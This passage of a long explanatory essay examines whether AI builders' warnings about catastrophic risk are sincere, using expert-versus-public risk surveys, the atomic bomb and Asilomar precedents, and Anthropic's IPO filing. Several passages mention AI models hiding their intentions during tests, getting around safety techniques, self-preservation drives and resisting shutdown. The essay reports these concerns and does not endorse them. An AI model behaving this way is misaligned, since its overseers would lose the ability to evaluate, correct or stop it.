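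AI doesn't follow this pattern. In the 2023 survey, AI authors in industry were no less worried than those in universities, and the two company leaders who give figures are more pessimistic than the typical academic.

### Learning to live with a dangerous job

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens proposed in 1982 that people in hazardous jobs may persuade themselves that their work is safe. They drew on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their choices. According to a summary by FEE, an American group that promotes free-market economics, workers first accept a dangerous job because it pays more. Later they convince themselves that it isn't dangerous, so they don't buy equipment that would protect them.

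A simple example shows why such a belief might survive. Suppose that fear of accidents spoils a worker's year as much as losing $500 would. A harness costs $100 a year and prevents injuries that would cost the worker $400 a year on average. Someone who believes the job is safe doesn't buy the harness, which makes that person $300 a year worse off on average. But the belief also removes $500 worth of fear, so the worker still comes out ahead by

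$500 − $300 = $200.

An AI engineer would give up even less personal safety by holding a comforting belief, because one engineer's caution barely changes the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If this reasoning is right, frontier labs should be full of people who have talked themselves out of worrying. Yoshua Bengio's account of suppressing his concern for years fits the theory well, but Evan Hubinger's public estimate of a risk above 10% does not.

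The evidence from ordinary jobs is mixed too. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries also perceived more risk. American workers received about $120 billion in extra pay for the risk of injury in 1990, according to Econlib's *Job Safety*. The extra pay is compatible with the theory, in which workers know about the danger when they take the job. The link between actual and perceived risk is harder to reconcile with workers completely denying the danger. They could still underestimate it, because a roofer who thinks every job is half as dangerous as it really is would still consider roofing more dangerous than office work.

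People can also relieve the discomfort without lowering their estimate of the risk, for example by believing that someone else would build AI anyway.

### How solid the pattern is

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts' judgements of risk with the public's. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately.

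This is surprising, because most of the nine studies reported that experts saw less risk. Rowe and Wright object that the early studies used weak methods and that later ones didn't separate expertise from social and demographic differences. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) lists the studies, which include the American and Canadian toxicologist surveys and Barke and Jenkins-Smith's work. Much of the evidence that experts see less risk is therefore open to these criticisms.

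The best-known early study had only 15 experts, the group mentioned earlier. Their risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three lay groups. But the researchers asked participants to rate "risk", which some lay people may have taken to include dread or lack of choice. Wright and colleagues also doubt that the same 15 people could have been experts on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans.

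These experts gave higher risk ratings than every lay group for 26 of the 30 hazards, the opposite of the usual pattern. The scale may have caused this. Participants scored each hazard relative to the least risky one, so anyone who thought the hazards differed enormously in risk would give high numbers to almost all of them.

Social differences between experts and the public complicate the later studies. About 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were men, and men tend to report less risk. If half the public are women and the difference between the sexes is again 20 points, this alone would create a gap of about 5 points. Education matters too, since college graduates in the American survey answered slightly more like toxicologists. Legislators and business people in the nuclear survey were also calm, which suggests that social position can affect people's answers even without expertise.

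The usual gap didn't appear in two of the nine studies. Managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw hazards there much as lay people did, and professional analysts rated the political risk of different countries much as undergraduates did. The oil managers are an especially useful comparison for AI's builders because their industry created the hazards they were judging.

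Experts may not be much more accurate either. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how likely people were to die from various causes. The underwriters did slightly better, but both groups overestimated the chances. Underwriters seldom find out whether they were right, because a customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Their training rewards them for agreeing with senior colleagues. AI's builders get even less feedback on extinction, and the information cascade described earlier could affect them similarly.

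Experts on established technologies often report less risk than the public, but these studies don't show that expertise, let alone building the technology, makes them calmer. There is therefore less reason than it first appeared to expect AI's builders to be calm.

### Nanotechnology scientists who worried more

The closest precedent in the surveys comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) surveyed about 1,000 American scientists whose work in the field had been cited at least five times, and 363 returned completed questionnaires by post. It also surveyed 1,015 American adults by telephone, using the same wording for both groups.

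The scientists were more optimistic than the public about benefits such as new medical treatments. They were also less worried about five of the seven listed risks: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots. But they worried more about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

Scheufele and colleagues give two reasons. Scientists and policymakers had been discussing how little research existed on the safety of nanomaterials, and campaigners had been pressing regulators rather than addressing the public. In 2006, for example, an environmental group asked the US government to regulate products containing tiny silver particles. Amazon and another retailer then removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products, and most people never noticed. So the scientists knew about unanswered questions that had hardly reached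 the public.

This suggests that expertise can increase worry when experts know safety research is missing. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss comparison of 375 lay people and 46 experts, found the usual pattern, with the public more concerned. An overall comparison can miss particular risks that experts consider neglected.

AI safety researchers are in a similar position when they say that nobody knows how to align a system smarter than its overseers. The public had also heard little about the problem until 2023. Since then, the warnings have been front-page news, so a lack of publicity can no longer explain much of the difference between how insiders and outsiders see the risk.

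The nanotechnology survey is a weaker precedent for fear of catastrophe. Of the seven risks, self-replicating robots come closest to a technology escaping human control, and the scientists worried about them less than the public did. They worried more than the public about toxic particles and pollution, which they could study in a laboratory. The survey also measured how many people agreed that a harm might occur, not how likely they thought it was. A scientist could agree that nanotechnology might cause new health problems while thinking the chance was 1%.

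### The physicists who built the atomic bomb

Some physicists feared atomic weapons before anyone had built one. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that in 1939 a handful of them asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany couldn't use it. Leo Szilard, who led this effort, then worked on the American bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and six other scientists on the project warned the US government in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race much harder to prevent. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead.

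The United States bombed two Japanese cities that August. Efforts to place atomic energy under international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The scientists were right about the arms race, but the Cold War ended without the nuclear war that many of them feared.

Szilard helped build the bomb because he thought a worse rival would otherwise get there first, and some AI builders give a similar reason for their work. But his fear of the weapon is easy to explain, because a bomb is meant to destroy. AI companies sell a product they expect to cure diseases and do people's work, and the catastrophe they fear would be a side effect.

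The physicists also considered an accident as large as any that AI's builders describe. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and concluded that the reaction would die out. AI's builders disagree about the risk partly because nobody can calculate from established equations whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

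### The biologists who paused their own work

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg was working with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Some of his material came from a virus that causes tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague named Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he decided not to continue the experiment.

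Other researchers soon put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria kept it. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter describing the experiments they considered most dangerous and asking scientists everywhere to suspend them. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules.

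The US National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines in 1976. Laboratories needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers at the exit for the most dangerous experiments. Some work also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

Within a few years, experience convinced researchers that the dangers were minimal, and officials relaxed the rules. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, found no documented harm to public health after 20 years and millions of experiments. By then, most such experiments no longer needed special regulation, and good high schools had added some of them to their lessons.

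Berg and Maxine Singer had helped organise the Asilomar conference, so they had some reason to present it as a success. But their conclusion about the danger also rests on what happened after most laboratories stopped using airlocks and weakened bacteria. If those precautions had been preventing disasters, harm should have appeared then.

The biologists resemble AI's builders more than the physicists do. They valued their technology, expected it to bring great benefits and warned of harm that nobody had yet seen. They also had little data, and some colleagues thought the danger was imaginary and turned out to be right. A sincere warning from the people who know a technology best can still be wrong, even when they give something up to act on it.

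Biologists could test their fears more safely than AI labs can, though. They could begin with weakened bacteria, watch what happened and relax the rules one step at a time. AI labs can test each new model too, but some builders fear that a capable enough model would hide its intentions during the tests.

The biologists also found it easier to stop. The National Institutes of Health paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke its rules. Commercial hopes already competed with worries about safety, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but the number of products grew steadily only from the mid-1980s. By contrast, AI companies were already selling their models to many customers when their employees asked in 2026 for a way to slow down.

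### What remains unusual about AI

These precedents make worried AI researchers look less unusual. Specialists have warned about their own fields before, especially when those fields were new and lacked safety research. A researcher who takes a poorly understood danger seriously doesn't contradict any firm finding about how experts think.

It is harder to find company leaders in other industries who gave similar warnings about their own products. The physicists and biologists who raised the alarm mostly worked for governments and universities, and the chemical managers thought their industry's risks were small. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk run companies that sell AI, yet both have put the chance of a disaster on the scale of civilisation at 10% or more.

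The contrast comes partly from the questions people were asked. Nobody asked the chemical managers for the odds that their industry would end civilisation, and a sensible answer would have been close to zero. Amodei might likewise rate the everyday risks of using Claude as low. The contrast may also come from how these people reached their jobs. The chemical managers worked in an established industry, whereas Amodei and Musk were already worried about where AI could lead when they helped found AI companies.

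## Does knowing AI better go with more worry or less?

Amodei and Musk were already worried when they helped found AI companies, whereas Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing the underlying methods before they became alarmed. The question is hard to answer partly because "knowing AI" can mean several things. A professor may know machine learning, the techniques that let software learn from examples, without having read a paper on alignment. A safety researcher may know the alignment literature well but be a weaker engineer. Someone at a frontier lab may have read little of that literature but spent weeks using a model that nobody outside the lab has seen.

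Three explanations make different predictions about what each kind of knowledge does.

| Explanation | Knowing machine learning | Knowing the safety literature | Using unreleased models | When the worry starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity calms people | Less worry | No clear prediction | Less worry | It fades with experience |
| The evidence is alarming | Little difference | More worry | More worry | After learning |
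| Worried people choose certain work | No clear prediction | More worry | More worry at labs that attract such people | Before learning |

The last column matters most. If safety researchers are more worried than other experts, either what they read persuaded them or they read it because they were already worried. Comparing the two groups once can't show which came first.

### Experts in machine learning

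*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, with about 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 short predictions about AI in ten years' time, chosen at random from a set of 71. They rated how likely each prediction was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The table converts their answers to a scale from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100.

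| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 71 predictions | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| can optimize itself | 58 | 45 | 30 | 43 |
| can recreate itself | 12 | 21 | 60 | 52 |
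| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

On average, the experts saw less risk than the public and more benefit (a benefit rating of 15 compared with −5), as expected from the familiarity effect. Brauner and colleagues estimated that experts also gave risk less weight in their overall judgment, about a third of the weight they gave benefit, compared with about half for the public. If a prediction seemed 10 points riskier, an expert would need about 3 extra points of benefit to like it as much as before, and a member of the public would need about 5. These weights describe how much a danger counts against a technology rather than how large people think the danger is, so an academic could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still want to go ahead.

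The experts rated most of the predictions as more likely than the public did, but they rated loss of control 42 points lower on likelihood. They rated its risk 13 points lower than the public did, slightly less than the average gap on risk of 15 points. So the two groups disagree mainly about whether people will lose control of AI, and no more than usual about how dangerous that would be.

Builders' fears centre on AI that improves itself, and the experts' answers about it were mixed. They thought AI that can optimize itself was likely and useful. Compared with the public, they rated it less risky but rated AI that can recreate itself riskier. About 25 experts rated each prediction (119 × 15 ÷ 71), and their answers varied so much that an average could easily be off by 12 points. The 8-point difference over AI that recreates itself may therefore be chance, but the 42-point difference over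 control almost certainly isn't.

Someone who put the risk of AI destroying humanity at 5% would probably choose the lowest or second-lowest of the six possible answers. So despite their score of −76, these experts may have held much the same view as the AI authors whose median estimate was 5%. They also answered back in early 2023, during the surge of media coverage that followed the first popular chatbots, according to Petrova (2026), *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*.

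The experts' calm may have causes other than familiarity with AI. More than three-quarters of them were men, compared with about half of the public, and men tend to report less risk. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to go into AI research, which would be the opposite of the selection effect that draws worried people to safety teams. And 62 of the 119 experts described themselves only as well informed or as having basic knowledge.

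The survey gives less support to the idea that seeing AI's benefits keeps people from seeing its dangers. People who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, but the correlation was much weaker among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). O'Donovan and colleagues describe a larger survey, by Luye Bao and two colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Amodei's mixture of enthusiasm and fear is common among people who study AI, though it seems at odds with the studies of nuclear power and food preservatives.

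### Experts in the safety literature

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew various technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. This idea also underlies Hubinger's worry about power-seeking agents. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

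People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (correlation −0.23). Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The table shows average answers by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

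| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
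| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The row on self-preservation is the closest to what instrumental convergence claims, and the groups barely differ on it. About half of all respondents agreed with that statement, although few knew the term "instrumental convergence". The groups disagree much more about whether AGI is close and whether an off switch would work. Someone could therefore accept a central idea of the safety literature and still think the risk is overstated, because they expect AGI to be distant or easy to stop.

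The samples behind this table are very small. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. About ten people, or 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their averages all match whole numbers divided by seven (11 ÷ 7 rounds to 1.57), so probably only seven of them answered these questions.

So few people could still produce the whole correlation. Suppose 100 people answer and 21 of them know the term. Eight are safety researchers, who all know it and give an average of 1.57. The other 92 average 3.27, the academics' figure, whether or not they know the term. The average among the 21 who know it is then

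(8 × 1.57 + 13 × 3.27) ÷ 21 ≈ 2.6,

compared with 3.27 among everyone else. With answers as varied as those in the survey, this gap amounts to a correlation of about −0.22, almost exactly what Field found. In this example, knowing the term makes no difference to anybody outside the safety group.

Knowing the vocabulary may also reflect which community someone belongs to. The rationalist community popularised much of it, so a student who joins a reading group may pick up the term and the worry together. A professor who independently fears that an AI would resist being switched off may never have heard the term. The same problem affects the higher estimates from AI authors who had thought a lot about the subject.

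Field also ran an experiment that gets around this problem. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

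That is some evidence against the view that sceptics would worry once they heard the argument, but it is weak. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. It took Yudkowsky's blog posts and a four-hour conversation to convince Tallinn.

Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, especially its harder topics. Critics of the safety field could cite this result, but it again depends largely on the handful of safety researchers, and Hinton and Bengio both know the methods deeply and are very concerned.

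### People with access to frontier models

No published survey has compared the risk estimates of lab staff by role or by access to unreleased models. The nearest thing is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked for other companies or non-profits.

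Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Frontier lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Most of those who had little concern about the risks were academics.

The interviewees themselves offered several reasons for this divide:

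- **Experience.** One former lab researcher said that people inside had watched old arguments against fast progress turn out to be false.
- **Selection.** Lab staff said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier labs.
- **Money.** Sceptics said that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.
- **Academic culture.** Universities reward criticism, and a doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion there could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

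These explanations could all be true. People at the labs also said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, so the people with access to new models also work where such talk is normal. The former lab researchers could help separate the effect of access from the effect of workplace culture, because they remember what they saw but no longer work in that culture. Their views on the path ahead were mixed. If seeing the models were enough to convince people, the former researchers should have sounded more like current staff. But there were only four of them, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

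China offers another rough test, since its labs also build very capable models. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly doubt an intelligence explosion and that Chinese companies just want to make money from AI. That would suggest culture matters more than access. But in the 2023 survey, AI researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction than other respondents did, so one professor's impression is weak evidence.

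The interviews have other limits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. They recruited others through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so even their academics had probably thought about the subject more than most. The interviewers asked about the automation of research but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe.

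Working in industry doesn't seem to make people more worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and in Field's study the small industry group was the most inclined to call catastrophic risk overstated. But most AI companies never train a frontier model, so these results can't show whether training one makes people more worried.

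In at least some cases, worry inside the labs extends beyond safety teams. According to Zeteo, Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. This work makes AI more capable. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported. Two cases are too few to show how common such views are among people who build the models.

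### Knowing enough to be unsure

Closer knowledge might also make people less certain, but not consistently calmer or more alarmed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. For example, engineers who trained an AI model remember the failed runs and the behaviour they never explained, while staff at a bank that buys the model see only the finished product.

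Uncertainty of this kind can raise an estimate on its own. Someone sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% will say 0.1%. Someone who finds 0.1% and 20% equally plausible should say

(0.1% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%.

The second person has lost the confidence to rule out a danger but hasn't discovered a new one. Leike's range of 10% to 90% fits this account, and so does Andreessen's 0%, since he invests in AI but doesn't build it. LeCun doesn't fit, because he knows the technology as well as anyone and is confident that the risk is tiny. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support MacKenzie's prediction, but they compared universities with firms and the public sector rather than comparing people by how closely they work with frontier models.

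### People who changed their minds

Selection into a field can't explain why people already in it change their views. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023. Christiano raised his short-term estimate in the autumn of 2026, while Hubinger and Dalrymple had lowered some of theirs.

Hinton and Bengio already understood the methods behind ChatGPT when it appeared, so a sudden gain in technical knowledge can't explain their alarm. But they did learn how much those methods could achieve. This supports the view that evidence persuaded them, and it counts against the familiarity effect, which should have kept them calm. Evidence may not fully explain Bengio's change of mind, though, since he recalls pushing his worries aside for years. He may also have needed to become willing to accept what followed from things he already knew.

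Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI described something similar in September 2026, when he wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios. A person can know an argument for years before taking it to heart, and a test of knowledge wouldn't show whether they had.

Hinton's public estimate of the risk hasn't risen as AI has advanced. He usually gave 10–20% in 2024, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo. This suggests that greater capability doesn't always lead to greater worry.

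Christiano may have changed his mind more about the timing of the risk than about its total size. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. In 2023 he had already put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. His September 2026 estimate of 15% over three years is three-quarters of that, so he could have kept the same overall estimate and decided that most of the danger lies in the next few years.

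Rapid progress has had a similar effect on other researchers. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for ten years, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the technology's speed keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. Good forecasters should be too slow about as often as they are too fast. If each surprise were equally likely to go either way, five in a row in the same direction would happen with a probability of

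(1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%.

A run like this is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but it is weak evidence about whether the resulting systems will be dangerous.

Most of the lab staff who spoke out in September 2026 appear to have made existing views more public rather than changed their minds. Hubinger had published his odds for particular threats long before, and Alex Turner said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his job at DeepMind. Altman's case is less clear. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that he and other OpenAI leaders had said a few days earlier that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase. In October 2025 he had said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously. His tone changed, but he gave no number at either date, so nobody can tell how much his estimate changed.

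The people who became less worried are just as informative. Dalrymple, Hubinger and the former safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso all knew the safety literature well, and loyalty to a worried community would have discouraged them from changing their minds. They mostly responded to evidence about how models behave, while Hinton, Bengio and Christiano responded mainly to evidence about what models can do. Learning more about AI can therefore increase or reduce worry, depending on which kind of evidence someone learns about and how much they think today's good behaviour reveals about later systems.

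Famous changes of mind are still a poor sample, because an engineer whose estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 30% may make the news, while one whose estimate falls to 5% probably won't mention it. Surveys of the whole field avoid that problem but rarely follow the same people over time. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of AI authors said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Concern may have grown as AI improved, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, and someone can want slower progress because of jobs or hacking without fearing extinction.

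### A study that could separate the explanations

A frontier lab could test the effect of access fairly easily, because some employees get to use a new model weeks before others. Researchers could ask all of them for the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date, once before anyone has access and again a few weeks later. If both groups started at an average of 10% and only the early users rose to 15%, seeing the model would be the likely cause, especially if the others also rose to 15% once they could use it. If the early users started at 15% and stayed there, the difference would come from which employees get early access.

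Surveying new recruits would similarly test for selection. A lab could ask them for an estimate of the risk on their first day and again every year, including after they leave. The survey would also need to record whether each person trains models, studies their safety or sells them, and to test knowledge of machine learning separately from knowledge of alignment. Field measured both kinds of knowledge, but only once and with too few safety researchers to separate the effect of reading about alignment from the effect of belonging to that group. An outside group would have to hold the answers in confidence, because employees might otherwise give the figure they thought their managers or colleagues wanted to hear.

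## Do builders say the same when it costs them?

Without a confidential survey of lab staff, the best evidence of whether builders mean what they say comes from occasions when saying it could lose them money or a job, or get them sued. Some may believe roughly the risk estimates they give, and others may say whatever benefits them, but many probably do some of each, shading a real belief up or down to suit an audience.

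### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because it requires a sacrifice an insincere person would not make. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees even when the job doesn't need what the degree taught.

Suppose that quitting a lab in protest would bring an engineer attention and job offers worth $200,000 but cost $1 million in shares. An engineer who only pretends to fear a catastrophe would lose $800,000 overall, and so would stay. One who truly fears a catastrophe might think that warning people is worth more than that, and quit. If the shares were worth only $100,000, either engineer might quit, so quitting would not show whether the fear was sincere.

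A signal is strong when sincere people are much more likely to send it. Imagine that 3% of sincere engineers would quit in protest but only 0.3% of insincere ones. Someone who first thought an engineer equally likely to be sincere or insincere should, after seeing the engineer quit, put the chance of sincerity at

3 ÷ (3 + 0.3) ≈ 91%.

An interview in which an engineer expresses worry is much weaker evidence of sincerity. If 60% of sincere engineers and 40% of insincere ones would give such an interview, it raises the chance that the engineer is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

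The table shows what each motive predicts for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If the concern is sincere | If it serves self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Early statements | Worry comes before the company or product | Worry appears once there is something to sell |
| Statements under legal liability | The warning stays about as strong as elsewhere | Only warnings that protect the company remain |
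| Private speech | At least as worried as public speech | Calmer than public speech |
| Conduct | People give up money, control or speed for safety | People pay only when it is cheap or good for business |

### Before there was anything to sell

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by discussing the dangers of superintelligent machines, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In the 2011 interview, he put the chance of human extinction soon after AI reached human level at 5% to 50%. He also named AI as his top risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

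DeepMind had no product in 2011, but it had shares to sell. Jaan Tallinn, who invested around that time, wanted founders who would talk to him about safety, so an insincere founder could have gained by sounding worried. The thesis is harder to explain this way, because most AI researchers then found such talk absurd and a new graduate had more to lose than gain by it.

Elon Musk said in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. At the time he ran a car company and a rocket company, and he didn't found his present AI company until 2023.

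In February 2015, ten months before he and others launched OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a sequel, he asked governments to regulate its development. At the time, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and had no AI model to advertise.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a project at Y Combinator, and their exchange led to OpenAI.

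These emails are better evidence than a speech, because neither man was writing for the public. But Altman was asking for support from a rich man who was known to fear AI. Musk accuses him in the lawsuit of exploiting that fear, though Musk has his own reasons to say so. Each side also chose which emails to release, so the ones most awkward for either side may still be private.

The emails also show that the founders partly feared what people would do with AI. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders of OpenAI, told Musk that they wanted to avoid a dictatorship built on AI, whether Demis Hassabis or Musk himself ended up in charge. People who write this in private clearly expect AI to be enormously powerful, but they don't necessarily expect it to escape human control.

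Dario Amodei's early public work was milder. In 2016, while at Google, he was a lead author on a well-known paper about AI accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside scenarios involving superintelligence as unnecessary to its argument. That might have been his view, or he might have been writing for academics who would have stopped reading if the paper had mentioned extinction.

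The founders therefore can't have invented the danger as a way to market chatbots, which did not exist until years later. Fundraising could explain some of what Altman and Legg said to people who shared their worry, but it explains Legg's thesis and Musk's remarks much less well. This evidence doesn't establish that these men still hold the same view, or that their current risk estimates are honest.

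### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). If such a filing contains a false statement or omits something important, US law lets investors sue the company and the directors who signed it. Six weeks earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how lawyers would handle the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor.

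Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers and regulators, had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence.

A selfish company with good lawyers would probably have included that sentence too. Suppose including it would scare off some buyers and cost the company $10 million, while leaving it out carried a 1% chance of a $5 billion lawsuit. Leaving it out would then cost $50 million on average. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk had just reached millions of people, which made leaving the sentence out even riskier. The sentence is reliable evidence that some people at Anthropic are worried, because a false claim about its own staff would expose the company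 to a lawsuit, but it is poor evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

The length of the warnings isn't much evidence either. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic's section ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words, and its risks presumably don't include the end of humanity.

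Some of the narrower admissions are more revealing because they could drive customers away from Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic says it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are as a result. A bank choosing an AI supplier has more reason to worry about a model that hides its aims than about human extinction. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law requires companies to disclose such problems if they matter to investors, so these admissions aren't purely voluntary. Still, they are consistent with what OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote about monitoring in September, when he was not selling shares.

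#### Where the company turned the warning down

Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot". He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

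The sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's IPO prospectus attributes the concern to unnamed people and gives no probability, although Amodei had publicly put the odds of civilisation collapsing at 10% to 25%. The website The State of AI had predicted, largely correctly, that the prospectus would present catastrophe as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds that the filing presents the harms as possible costs to Anthropic.

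Lawyers write most prospectuses in this guarded way, so one cautious sentence wouldn't prove much. But Amodei and his company also emphasized different things to different audiences in 2026.

| Audience | When | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of Amodei's essay | January | It is deeply unclear whether society is mature enough to handle the power AI will bring |
| Viewers of a documentary | June | The odds that civilisation collapses are 10% to 25% |
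| Readers of the prospectus | October | Some people have raised concerns about existential risk |
| Viewers of the video for investors | November | AI could bring an "age of miracles" if "we do this right" |

The "age of miracles" line comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Amodei also told investors in the video that the company had to manage the risks carefully. He has expressed optimism to other audiences too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January essay, he recalls an earlier essay that described a future in which AI had gone well. The four messages don't contradict one another, but the one to prospective shareholders was softer because it gave the warning without the number.

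#### Safety as a selling point

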